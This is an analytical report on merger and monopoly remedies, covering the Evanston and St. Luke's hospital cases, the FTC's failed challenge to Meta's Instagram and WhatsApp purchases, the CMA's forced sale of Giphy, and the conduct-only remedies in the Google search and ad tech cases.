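The arbitrator was supposed to choose the price that would be fair if the merger had never happened. That standard was hard to apply eight years later, because the two hospitals had not competed since 1999. Rosch thought the remedy would be useless without arbitration, and wrote that the only alternative was to order a sale after all.

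In July 2008 Evanston, soon known as NorthShore, wrote to insurers offering to reopen their contracts within 60 days. According to Chang, some declined and the others did not reply. That is a poor result for a remedy meant to restore competition, but it does not prove that prices were already fair. The insurers may have expected to gain nothing from bargaining with two parts of the same company, or may have wanted all three hospitals anyway. Some may not have received the letter.

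William Vogt, the economist for the buyers of hospital care who sued NorthShore, said the FTC's remedy was highly unlikely to restore competition. He was paid by one side, but the bargaining model independently supports his view. NorthShore argued that insurers had lost their right to damages by ignoring the letter. Chang refused to dismiss the claims on that ground, partly because the letter had not mentioned giving up that right and partly because a jury might find that renegotiating would have been pointless.

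NorthShore settled the lawsuit, which was filed in 2007, for $55 million without admitting the allegations. The settlement came in December 2023, weeks before trial and almost 24 years after the merger. The Daily Northwestern reported that Chang later approved it. The sum is little more than twice the extra revenue that Neaman had reported after ten months. The settlement compensated some buyers for past prices, but it did not make Highland Park an independent hospital again for future patients and insurers.

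### St. Luke's and Saltzer

St. Luke's, a hospital system based in Boise, Idaho, wanted to buy the Saltzer Medical Group in nearby Nampa. Fischer, Lowery and Powers explain in *Ninth Circuit Affirms Divestiture of Consummated Physician Practice Acquisition* that St. Luke's would acquire the group's assets and hire its doctors' services under a five-year agreement. Two competing providers, Saint Alphonsus and Treasure Valley Hospital, sued St. Luke's in November 2012. The deal closed on December 31, and the FTC and the state of Idaho filed their own lawsuit in March 2013.

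St. Luke's did not have to notify the FTC that it was buying Saltzer. It paid about $25 million, according to the legal news site JD Supra, which was below the notification threshold of $70.9 million that the law firm Hinshaw gives for that time. Competitors partly made up for the missing notice. The FTC did not sue Evanston until the hospitals had raised prices and made patients dependent on new services.

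The FTC had correspondingly less price evidence in Idaho than at Evanston, where it could measure several years of increases, so it relied largely on a prediction from the structure of the market. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all competitors' percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. In adult primary care in Nampa, the purchase raised the index by 1,607 points to 6,219, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service. Evanston's merger had raised it by only 384 points, to 2,739.

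Judge B. Lynn Winmill also found that insurers would need Nampa doctors in their networks. New practices could not easily open in time to give insurers an alternative. Saltzer had been Nampa's largest adult primary care group before St. Luke's bought it, so insurers would find it hard to refuse a higher price. St. Luke's answered that the purchase would make care more efficient. Its supporters could also point to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, which encouraged hospitals and doctors to work more closely together.

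Winmill ordered St. Luke's to give up Saltzer's doctors and assets, rejecting its offer to follow conduct rules instead. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld his order and called divestiture the "customary form of relief" for an illegal merger. Winmill ruled just over a year after the merger, whereas the FTC decided against separating Evanston's hospitals more than seven years after they merged. The difference in time probably doesn't fully explain the different outcomes, because St. Luke's also closed its deal while competitors were suing to stop it.

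### What happened to Saltzer

Carrying out the divestiture order took longer than winning it. St. Luke's appealed, and the appeals court later refused an FTC request to speed up the separation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FTC fails to speed up St. Luke's divestiture of Saltzer*. In December 2015 the district court required a trustee to negotiate the divestiture. Judge Winmill also ordered St. Luke's to maintain Saltzer's assets and appointed a monitor (Winmill, *Order to Maintain Assets and Appointing a Monitor and a Divestiture Trustee*). The court approved the separation on May 2, 2017, more than three years after ordering it.

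After the separation, Saltzer came under new management and ownership rather than simply returning to its old position. Change Healthcare, a Tennessee management company, began running it as an independent practice, the FTC reported. By early 2019 a property and investment venture owned the group. It had 39 doctors at eight locations when Intermountain, another hospital system, agreed to take it over in 2020, according to Intermountain Healthcare (2020). It was then treating 102,000 patients a year, so the separation had not left it too weak to operate.

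In January 2024 Saltzer announced that it would sell or close all its operations. Its annual patient count had fallen below 80,000 (Ashcraft, 2024, *Saltzer Health, an Intermountain Health company in Idaho, may soon shut its doors*). Saltzer blamed higher costs since the pandemic and contracts that had not developed as it hoped. It told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that it had been losing several million dollars a month. It closed on March 29.

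The closure was a loss for an area with few doctors. Ashcraft cites a local health assessment that found 37 primary care doctors per 100,000 residents in the district southwest of Boise, about half the statewide rate. Some of Saltzer's doctors planned to join other groups or open their own clinics. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Intermountain Idaho physician group closes; 10 locations affected*, Saint Alphonsus, which had sued to stop the original purchase, bought Saltzer's surgery center and two urgent care centers.

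Saltzer closed seven years after the separation, following a pandemic and two changes of owner, so it would be unfair to blame the court's order alone. St. Luke's might have kept the practice open, or it might have closed some of the same clinics. The order let insurers bargain with Saltzer separately from St. Luke's for several years, but nobody seems to have measured how much that saved them.

### Keeping businesses apart during the case

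Some of the damage from a merger happens during the litigation, and a hold-separate order can limit it by keeping the companies' operations apart until the case is decided. Such orders predate the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. In 1955 the government sued to stop a merger involving Brown Shoe, and the judge let the companies merge the next year but made them operate separately.

ProMedica, an Ohio health system, agreed to a similar arrangement before it closed its own merger. About five months later the FTC brought a case, and a federal judge extended the arrangement until the agency could obtain a final remedy. The FTC then ordered a complete divestiture, which an appeals court upheld in 2014. The Idaho case shows that businesses can be separated without such an interim arrangement, but Saltzer spent more than four years under St. Luke's ownership before it left.

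Keeping an acquired business separate takes work. In the Ottobock case, a special manager ran the acquired prosthetics business, a monitor oversaw it, and FTC staff met regularly with both. Ottobock argued at trial that its compliance with this arrangement showed the purchase had done no harm. The FTC disagreed, because two businesses with the same owner have less reason to compete even if they keep separate offices and staff.

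Evanston's negotiating teams had the same weakness. A hold-separate order lasts only until the case ends, but the FTC's order for Evanston was meant to last 20 years and did not require a sale afterward.

### Measuring success

The FTC has twice reviewed how its divestiture orders turned out, in *A Study of the Commission's Divestiture Process* (1999) and *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017). In the first study, it mainly judged success by whether the buyer was operating in the market. In the second, it used a harder test, whether competition had stayed at or returned to its earlier level within a few years. Both studies found that buyers of a complete, running business did better than buyers of selected assets. That finding supports orders like the one for Saltzer, where the court separated a whole practice.

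The 1999 definition is weak because a company can stay in business without putting much pressure on its competitors. Even the stricter test depends on judging what competition would have looked like without the merger, and in both studies the FTC was assessing its own orders. Kwoka and Valletti's count of how often divested assets left the market is a useful check because it doesn't rely on the agency's opinion, but its result also depends on when the count is made. Saltzer was still treating patients four years after its separation but closed within seven.

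## Meta's purchases of Instagram, WhatsApp and Giphy

The distance between Evanston's hospitals and Highland Park was the same in 2007 as when they merged, so the FTC could still describe the market that the merger had changed. Social media changes much faster. The FTC sued in 2020 to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but by the time a judge ruled, people were using the apps so differently that the agency could no longer prove a monopoly. Britain's competition authority did make the company, now called Meta, sell Giphy, a library of short looping animations, but it had stepped in within weeks of that purchase.

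### Thirteen years from purchase to judgment

Facebook bought Instagram, a photo-sharing app, for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp, a messaging service, for $19 billion in 2014. The FTC reviewed both deals and let them go ahead, but in December 2020 it sued Facebook over both.

The FTC argued that Facebook had held a monopoly since 2011 in "personal social networking", meaning apps that people use to keep up with friends and family, and that it had kept this monopoly by buying the companies most likely to threaten it. The agency counted only four apps in this market: Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small one called MeWe. It did not include WhatsApp, but it believed Facebook had bought WhatsApp to stop it from building its own social network.

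Judge James Boasberg doubted the FTC's case from the start. He dismissed the first complaint in 2021 because the FTC had asserted Facebook's monopoly without supporting the claim. In 2022 he let an amended version proceed but warned that it would be hard to prove. The trial took more than six weeks in the spring of 2025, and he ruled for Meta that November (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). The FTC obtained no remedy, nearly five years after it sued and 13 years after the Instagram deal.

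Before the lawsuit, the law professor Scott Hemphill urged the FTC to seek a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order, before Meta could integrate its messaging services and make a breakup harder. The FTC opened its investigation a week after meeting him but never sought an injunction. It later hired Hemphill as an expert witness, and Judge Boasberg doubted his objectivity because Hemphill had campaigned for the case.

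### Why the monopoly had to exist in 2025

The FTC sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it go straight to a federal court when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The agency needs only a "reason to believe" to file a case, but it needs a "proper showing" to get a temporary order and "proper proof" to get a permanent one. Boasberg held that all three must concern a current or imminent violation, so the wording limits what the FTC can win as well as when it can sue.

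Since monopoly power is part of the offence, a current violation requires a current monopoly. The FTC argued that a past violation should be enough if it was still harming competition. Boasberg replied that this "might be a sensible statutory scheme", but that Congress had not enacted it.

The judge therefore never decided whether Facebook broke the law when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. He accepted that personal social networking may have been a separate market in 2012, in 2014 or when the FTC sued in 2020. In 2021 he had ruled that the FTC could challenge an old purchase as long as the company still owned what it had bought. Keeping Instagram could be a violation in 2025, but only if Meta was still a monopolist that year.

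This is a natural reading of the words, but it has the odd result that a company could buy its main competitor, profit from the lack of competition for ten years, and keep everything if a new competitor appeared before the trial.

### The decline of friends' posts

By January 2025, Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. They mostly watched short videos by strangers, which an algorithm had picked for them. Faster and cheaper mobile data had made video practical on phones, recommendation algorithms had improved, and people had moved much of their socializing into private messages and group chats.

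TikTok, an app built around such videos, launched in the United States in 2018. It had 93 million monthly American users by September 2020 and more than 170 million by early 2025. Meta responded by copying it with Reels, a feature it added to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. It spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024. Boasberg remarked that he had not mentioned TikTok in his 2021 and 2022 opinions, though by the time of the trial it was Meta's fiercest rival.

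The FTC argued that Meta had neglected friends' posts because its users had nowhere else to go. Surveys showed that users wanted more of these posts. But when Facebook raised or lowered the amount of friends' content in some users' feeds by 20 percent, the time those users spent on Facebook hardly changed. When Instagram withheld Reels from a control group, users who had Reels spent almost 50 percent more time on the app than those who didn't.

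Boasberg gave more weight to users' behavior than to their stated opinions. That is reasonable up to a point, but time spent on an app is a better measure of what earns Meta money than of what people are glad to have. He also accepted that the apps may have improved and still be worse than they would have been with more competition. Proving that would require knowing how Instagram would have developed as an independent company, which nobody can test.

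### Paying people to put Instagram down

To define a market, economists usually imagine a single firm that controls every product in it. If that firm could profitably raise prices by about 5 percent, the market is defined correctly. If too many customers would switch to another product, that product belongs in the market too. Facebook and Instagram are free, so the equivalent of a price increase is making the apps worse, for example by adding more advertisements. Nobody had measured how users would respond to a change that small, so Boasberg had to rely on evidence about larger ones.

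He thought the best piece of evidence was an experiment by John List, an economist working for Meta. List recruited 6,000 people and tracked their phone use for four weeks. For the next four weeks he paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, while a control group received a fixed weekly sum. The group paid to cut back reduced its use by about two thirds.

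List then looked at which apps people spent the freed time on. People might switch to YouTube simply because they already used it a lot, so he divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of their time before the payments. A ratio above 1 means people chose the app more than expected from their earlier use.

| Where the time went | People paid to use Facebook less | People paid to use Instagram less |
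|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Snapchat, which the FTC considered Meta's closest competitor, came behind both apps that the FTC had left out. However, the highest number in the table supports the FTC's original objection to the Instagram purchase. People who gave up Facebook turned disproportionately to Instagram, so an independent Instagram might well have been Facebook's strongest competitor. This didn't help the FTC in 2025, because TikTok and YouTube were also close enough competitors to matter.

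India's 2020 ban on TikTok provided a longer test. List compared India with an average of other countries, weighted to match India's earlier pattern of use. Nine months into the ban, Indians were spending over 60 percent more time on Facebook, while time spent in the comparison group had not changed. Their time on Instagram had risen 150 percent, against about 25 percent in the comparison group.

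Three outages pointed the same way:

- When Meta's apps went down for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most use and YouTube came second. Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok.
- When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58 or 72 percent more than on earlier weekends, depending on the measurement, and Facebook 10 or 12 percent more.
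- When YouTube failed for 90 minutes in 2018, time on Facebook rose by 7 percent.

Boasberg admitted that none of this evidence tests a small, lasting drop in quality. Bans and outages remove an app completely, List's payments lasted only four weeks, and India is a different market. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), an advocacy group that supports the FTC's appeal, objects that he treated such experiments as decisive.

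The FTC also had a subtler objection, based on the Cellophane fallacy. A monopolist that already charges too much has pushed its customers to the point of leaving, so even poor alternatives look like strong competitors. Boasberg thought the effect was small here, because Facebook users who saw no advertisements spent only 7 percent more time on the app. Economists who support Meta say the FTC cannot dismiss the evidence without showing that prices are above market levels, according to MLex's *Economists back Meta on appeal against US FTC monopolization claims* (2026).

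Meta had tripled the number of advertisements without losing many users, and in a brief after the trial, the FTC (2025) argued that this proved it had a monopoly. Boasberg accepted the same fact but concluded that the advertisements had become better targeted and that people barely minded them. Either explanation could be true, but the FTC had not measured for itself how users switch between apps, and that probably hurt its case more than any flaw in Meta's experiments did.

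With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30 percent of the time people spent in the market. Even without YouTube, Meta's share was 54 percent by Hemphill's own figures. Courts seldom find a monopoly when a company's market share is below about 65 percent.

### The appeal

The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal. Its spokesperson said that Meta's "staggering market power" was clear in 2020 (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). Observers expected the ruling to be hard to overturn (Koenig, *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit*, 2026). Appeals courts usually defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, so the FTC's best chance is probably the timing question, which is purely legal.

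In its opening brief in May, the FTC said that no other court had required it to prove a violation at the time of the court's decision, according to MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026). It argued that the words "is violating" only set a condition for filing a lawsuit. On this view, a court should first decide whether Meta had an illegal monopoly in 2020, and consider the current market only when choosing a remedy.

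Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia agree. The Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, the District of Columbia, Delaware, Florida* (2026) lists six federal appeals courts that judged a company's market power by the facts up to the filing of the complaint. The states also warn that Boasberg's rule rewards delay, because a defendant controls most of the evidence and could hand over fresh data when its market share was falling but avoid doing so when its share was rising. They offer this as a hypothetical and don't accuse Meta of doing it.

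The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) gives the best reply on Meta's side. Another part of the same Act covers a company that "has been or is using" unfair methods, so Congress evidently knew how to include past conduct. In April 2021, four months after suing Facebook, the FTC told Congress that courts were reading section 13(b) as excluding past conduct, and asked it to add the words "has violated". The House passed the change but the Senate did not. A member of Congress introduced a similar bill in July 2026.

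The Chamber is more convincing on what the statute means than on whether the result is harmless. It argues that a company whose monopoly disappears before trial has lost it to competition, and that the FTC could have asked for a temporary order if it feared delay. But a temporary order in 2020 could only have stopped Meta from combining its apps further. It could not have kept the market unchanged until trial, because no court would have stopped TikTok from growing.

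The FTC might still lose even if a court assessed competition as of 2020, when the agency sued. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025), a law firm's commentary, calls the timing point critical to the decision. But India banned TikTok before the FTC sued, and Meta's outage came less than a year after the suit, when Reels was new. Both events suggest that TikTok was already a serious competitor, though a smaller one. In 2021 Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing the time its active users spent on Facebook by 4 to 7 percent, so a judge looking only at 2020 would have a closer question to decide.

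The FTC was still pressing its appeal in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026), and the appeals court had not ruled by early December. If the agency wins, the case will probably go back to the trial court. Even on the FTC's own theory, the judge would then choose a remedy for the market as it is at that point, including TikTok, so he could find that Meta broke the law and still let it keep Instagram.

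### Other plaintiffs, other clocks

Boasberg's timing rule comes from section 13(b), which only the FTC uses. The Justice Department sues under the Sherman Act, and states and private plaintiffs seek injunctions under section 16 of the Clayton Act. Neither law has the "is violating" condition, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce concedes. The Justice Department could therefore win its search case against Google on past conduct and argue about the present at the remedy stage. The wording "has been or is using" applies in the FTC's own administrative trials, such as the one against Evanston.

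Courts can reject claims from states and private plaintiffs who wait too long to sue. A group of states sued over Instagram and WhatsApp in December 2020, alongside the FTC. Boasberg dismissed the states' case as too late in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. Defendants cannot use this defence against the federal government, which is why the FTC's case survived to trial.

In a separate lawsuit, which was on appeal in June 2026, Facebook users claim that the company's monopoly let it take their personal data without paying for it, according to MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026). If they win, the court is more likely to award them compensation than to separate Instagram from Meta.

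### Giphy: sold after three years

Facebook bought Giphy in May 2020 for a reported $400 million. Many messaging and social media apps, including Facebook's competitors, let their users search Giphy's library. British law does not require companies to announce a merger in advance, so Facebook could close the deal before any review. But the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's merger regulator, can investigate a completed merger and order a sale without first going to court.

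In June 2020 the CMA issued a hold-separate order that covered Facebook's business worldwide. Facebook asked to be excused from much of the order, but lost in a specialist tribunal and then in the Court of Appeal. In October 2021 the CMA fined the company £50.5 million, nearly all of it for deliberately failing to report on its compliance. Without those reports, the CMA could not tell whether Facebook was running Giphy as a separate business.

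The following month the CMA ordered Meta to sell Giphy. It thought Meta could cut off competitors such as TikTok and Snapchat from Giphy's library, or make them hand over more data about their users. It also thought Giphy might have become a competitor in British display advertising, where Meta had about half the market. Giphy had begun to let American brands pay for prominent placement of their animations, and Meta shut that business down after the purchase.

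Meta challenged this prediction about a company that had never sold an advertisement in Britain. In June 2022 the tribunal upheld most of the CMA's reasoning but found that it had wrongly withheld evidence from Meta. The CMA reconsidered the case and reached the same conclusion in October, and Meta stopped contesting the decision. In May 2023 Shutterstock, which licenses stock photographs, agreed to buy Giphy for $53 million.

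Meta sold Giphy for over 80 percent less than it had paid three years earlier. Meta had to sell, and every potential buyer knew it. Technology companies were also worth less than at their 2021 peak, and Giphy had told the CMA that younger users found its animations embarrassing. The low price does not make the remedy a failure, because Meta bore the loss. There is more reason to doubt the remedy because the sale did not restore Giphy's advertising business to what it had been in 2020, and Shutterstock had to rebuild it.

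The CMA succeeded where the FTC has so far failed partly because it ruled on Giphy 18 months after the purchase, while the market it had set out to protect still existed. Giphy was also much easier to separate than Instagram would be. It was a small service that already worked inside other companies' apps, and Meta agreed to keep using it as a customer, so the change of owner barely affected users. Instagram had been part of Facebook for eight years before anyone sued.

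## Google: illegal monopolies left in one piece

Meta kept Instagram because the FTC could not prove that Meta still had a monopoly. Two federal judges ruled that Google did have illegal monopolies, one in internet search and the other in the technology that sells advertising space on websites. Both judges refused to make Google sell any part of its business and ordered conduct rules instead. Including the Meta case, federal enforcers have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

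### The Microsoft breakup that never took effect

The leading precedent is the case against Microsoft. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in May 1998 over the company's efforts to protect Windows, its operating system, from Netscape's web browser. Programs that ran in a browser could work on any operating system, so a successful browser might have made Windows less important. In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software. He suspended the order, including its conduct rules, while Microsoft appealed.

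A year later the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but it threw out the breakup. Jackson had refused to hear evidence about the remedy, had not properly explained how a split would help, and had talked privately to reporters about the case. The Justice Department gave up on a breakup that September and settled in November 2001. Another judge approved most of the settlement a year later.

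Microsoft had to let computer makers promote rival software and give other companies the technical information they needed to work with Windows. The rules were supposed to last five years, but parts of them ran until 2011 because Microsoft was slow to document some of its technology. Three writers on antitrust enforcement later called the oversight "much longer and rockier than either Microsoft or the enforcers had anticipated". The Justice Department quoted that line in *Government Plaintiffs' Rebuttal* (2025), its slides for closing argument in the advertising case.

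The appeals court also made future breakups harder to win. To prove that a company illegally maintained a monopoly, the government only has to show that the company's conduct was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to that monopoly. It does not have to prove that a rival would otherwise have succeeded, because the company's own conduct created that uncertainty. For a breakup, however, the court wanted a clearer sign that the illegal conduct had actually created or preserved the company's market power. Without one, the usual remedy is an order to stop the illegal conduct.

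This causation test sensibly protects a company that broke the law but owes most of its success to a good product, since a breakup would take away something it had earned. But when a company stops its rivals early, very little evidence remains of what they would have done. Although that uncertainty helps the government at trial, under this test it helps the company when the judge chooses a remedy.

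| | Microsoft | Google search | Google advertising technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | May 1998 | October 2020 | January 2023 |
| Ruling that it broke the law | April 2000 | August 2024 | April 2025 |
| What the government wanted to split off | Windows from other software | Chrome, and possibly Android | The AdX exchange, and possibly the DFP ad server |
| Decision on a breakup | Ordered June 2000, overturned June 2001 | Refused September 2025 | Refused September 2026 |
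| Final judgment with conduct rules | November 2002 | December 2025 | Still a draft in early October 2026 |

### Search: Google keeps Chrome

For years Google paid Apple, phone makers and other companies to make it the default search engine in their browsers and on their devices, and the payments reached tens of billions of dollars a year. Most people keep the default, and their searches give Google data it uses to improve its results. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google's exclusive contracts had illegally maintained its monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results.

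The government asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, its web browser, and to leave open a possible later sale of Android, its phone operating system. Mehta refused both and wrote that the government had "overreached", in a passage reprinted in *Antitrust*, a set of course materials (Picker, 2025). Google had imposed the illegal restraints through its contracts, not through its ownership of Chrome or Android. Mehta also applied the causation test from the Microsoft case and found the link between those contracts and Google's dominance too weak to justify a forced sale.

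The judge also rejected a ban on all payments for default placement, because he expected it to harm third parties such as browser makers that depend on Google's money. His six-year order lets Google pay to be the default but not for exclusivity. For example, Google may not stop a partner from offering a rival search engine, or make a payment depend on keeping Google's product in place for more than a year. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its user data and information about its search index, and supply them with search results and text ads. A technical committee helps the government enforce these rules.

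Mehta gave the government the usual benefit of the doubt, but only where doubts remained after he had weighed the evidence for each proposal. He rejected several proposals for lack of evidence. The benefit of the doubt therefore helped the government more with the wording of the conduct rules than with the big decisions.

Settling the wording of the judgment took three months. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in December 2025 that the two sides had read Mehta's September ruling so differently that they submitted competing drafts. Google wanted competitors who receive its data to prove every year that they still qualify, while the government preferred audits when suspicion arose. Mehta sided with Google, because an audit examines past conduct and by then "it may be too late" to prevent the harm. The government has much the same worry about Google, because a committee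 will have to check the company's own compliance largely after the fact.

### How chatbots changed the remedy

Generative AI was a minor issue when Mehta heard the evidence on whether Google had broken the law. By the time he considered remedies, he saw chatbots as a serious new threat to traditional search engines. This made him both extend the remedy and hold back from stronger measures.

Mehta extended the remedy to chatbots because Google might use its dominance in search to win that market as well. The limits on exclusive contracts therefore cover Google's Gemini app, and AI companies can apply for the search data Google must share. Mehta named OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, among the companies that should have no trouble renewing their eligibility. Google objected that chatbots were outside the markets it had monopolized, but Mehta replied that the court could stop the effects of illegal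 conduct from spreading into a new market.

The two sides then disagreed about what counts as an AI product. The government's definition covered anything that used generative AI, which would have included features in Gmail and Google Photos that have nothing to do with search. Google's definition covered little beyond Gemini and Google Assistant. Mehta defined them as products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics.

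Mehta was also cautious because of AI. He thought the new AI companies had a better chance of competing with Google than traditional search companies had had in decades, and he didn't want to interfere heavily in a market that was already changing. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, thinks events have proved Mehta wrong, since Google has been adding its own AI to search.

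The delay had some benefit. If a court had written the rules in 2020, it would probably have left chatbots out, and Google could have bought exclusive placement for Gemini as it had for search. But the delay also gave Google several more years of searches, data and profits with which to build Gemini, and the order does not take those profits away.

### The search appeal

Both sides have appealed. Google mainly argues that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), and that Apple and others chose Google because it was the best search engine. Google also disputes how Mehta defined the markets, whether its browser contracts were exclusive, and his power to order data sharing and include AI products.

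The government wants the appeals court to uphold all of that and add the payment ban. The Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) argues that Mehta never decided whether competition could recover without a ban, and that he put other concerns ahead of effective relief. The states say Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

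Appeals courts usually give trial judges a lot of freedom in choosing remedies. That should help the government defend the data sharing, but it makes Mehta's refusal to ban payments harder to challenge. The government responds that he applied the wrong legal standard, which an appeals court can correct without second-guessing his judgment of the facts.

The government has not used its cross-appeal to ask for Chrome again, so Google will probably keep the browser whoever wins. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The appeals court had not set a date when the government filed its brief on October 21.

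The conduct rules have led to new disputes in Mehta's court. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the government is demanding measures beyond his order. Supervising a company's behavior tends to produce such disputes, and a completed sale of Chrome would have left less to supervise.

### Advertising: three tools with one owner

News publishers often auction the advertising space on a page while it loads. The publisher's ad server, the software that chooses which ad appears, gets bids from ad exchanges, which collect them from the tools advertisers use to buy space. Google owns a major product at each stage: the ad server DFP, the exchange AdX, and the buying tool AdWords. The business brought in $30 billion last year, about 8 percent of the revenue of Google's parent company, according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke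 antitrust law*.

Google acquired DFP when it bought the advertising company DoubleClick in 2008. The Justice Department and several states sued almost 15 years later, and the case went to trial in September 2024. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied DFP and AdX together. Publishers who wanted bids on good terms from the many advertisers on AdWords had to use both. She did not find the DoubleClick purchase illegal, so the government could not simply ask her to undo it.

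The Justice Department asked for three structural changes. It wanted Google to sell AdX, its ad exchange, publish the code that picks the winning ad in DFP, its ad server for publishers, and possibly sell the rest of DFP later. Judge Leonie Brinkema rejected all three on September 2, 2026. In a 106-page opinion that the court unsealed two weeks later, she called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed".

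### Why Brinkema refused a sale

One of Brinkema's objections was that the government had no committed buyer. Its lawyer Julia Tarver Wood admitted this at closing argument, according to Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire*. Digiday also reports that Brinkema had pointed out during the trial that even an obvious candidate such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review.

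This is a real difficulty, but it would be unfair to expect a signed buyer before a judge has ordered a sale. According to Montoya, potential buyers testified that they were interested but could not commit until they had examined the business. Google could in principle have spun off AdX to its own shareholders without a buyer, as Standard Oil and AT&T did with their subsidiaries. But AdX runs on Google's own systems, so it would be much harder to set up as a separate business than an oil company with its own refineries.

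Another objection was the technical work a sale would require. The Justice Department proposed that Google move AdX fully to the buyer, along with its customer records, data on past bids and the tables that match users across advertising systems. Google's lawyer Karen Dunn said that moving customers "would take years", according to The Current, a news site owned by The Trade Desk, an advertising company whose representative testified for a sale. The Justice Department (2025) had promised before the trial to show that a sale was technically feasible. Brinkema accepted that a breakup would be too complex.

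Google's illegal conduct created some of that complexity. In her 2025 ruling, Brinkema found that Google tied its products together partly "through contractual policies and technological integration". Letting a company keep two products because they are hard to separate is odd when the court has found that it joined them illegally. A court still has to consider the publishers who would suffer if a separation went badly, but that concern should affect how a sale happens more than whether it happens.

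Brinkema also doubted at trial that anyone could predict what advertising technology would look like in three to five years. In her opinion, she wrote that AI had not yet changed advertising technology as much as it had changed search, but that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could make a long breakup obsolete before it was finished.

This reasoning is weaker than the similar argument in the Meta case. TikTok had already taken users from Meta before the judge ruled, whereas Brinkema relied on a disruption she expected but had not yet seen. In her 2025 ruling, she had predicted that AI would further benefit Google's advertising business because Google has so much data and technical skill. AI may well shrink the market if people get answers from chatbots and visit fewer websites, but that would hurt publishers without giving them a choice of ad servers.

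Finally, she thought that conduct rules would achieve much the same thing as a sale. She agreed with Google that courts don't use divestiture to remedy illegal tying. An order letting customers use two products separately does seem the natural remedy for tying them together. Although she didn't order a sale, the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) points out that she rejected Google's claim that ending a monopoly is not a proper aim of such cases.

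### What Google must do instead

Many of the rules involve Prebid, free software that publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges at once. According to the Justice Department and Montoya, the main requirements are:

- AdX must work with Prebid and send real-time bids to ad servers that compete with DFP.
- DFP must work with Prebid and treat other exchanges in the same way as AdX.
- AdWords may not steer bids toward AdX or DFP unless an advertiser's instructions about its return on investment call for it.
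- Google must give publishers more data about its auctions and explain how they work.

The rules cover only display advertisements on ordinary websites. They do not apply to mobile apps, video or connected television, or to DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers. Brinkema also rejected nearly all the anti-retaliation provisions the government wanted.

A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance. According to *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026), the rules will take effect 60 days after the final judgment and run for six years. Brinkema expects Google to finish the changes within 15 months.

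The government asked for 15 years, and Google proposed six. Montoya links the shorter term to the decision not to order a sale. The shorter term also fits Brinkema's view that the market will soon look different, and it matches the length of the search order. But it leaves the rules fully in force for only about five years, after more than a decade of illegal conduct, and Google will still own all three products when the rules expire.

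### Can rules replace a sale?

The government argued mainly that a sale would remove Google's incentive to cheat. Google earns money whenever its exchange, AdX, wins an auction, and it also owns the ad server that many publishers use to run those auctions. Matthew Huppert, a government lawyer, predicted that Google would "test boundaries every step of the way". Rajeev Goel, who runs the rival exchange PubMatic, testified that nobody could list in advance all the ways Google might compete unfairly.

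Goel and most of the other witnesses who supported a sale would gain from a weaker Google. The government also had evidence that Google had invented new tactics when it withdrew old ones and had violated orders from foreign competition authorities over the same practices. Montoya reports that Brinkema gave this evidence little weight.

In its post-trial brief, Google argued that the government's only real reason for wanting a sale was distrust, and that the law does not allow a breakup on that basis. It offered longer monitoring and rules against evasion. Brinkema held that courts do not order sales just to be certain a company will have no incentive to break the law again.

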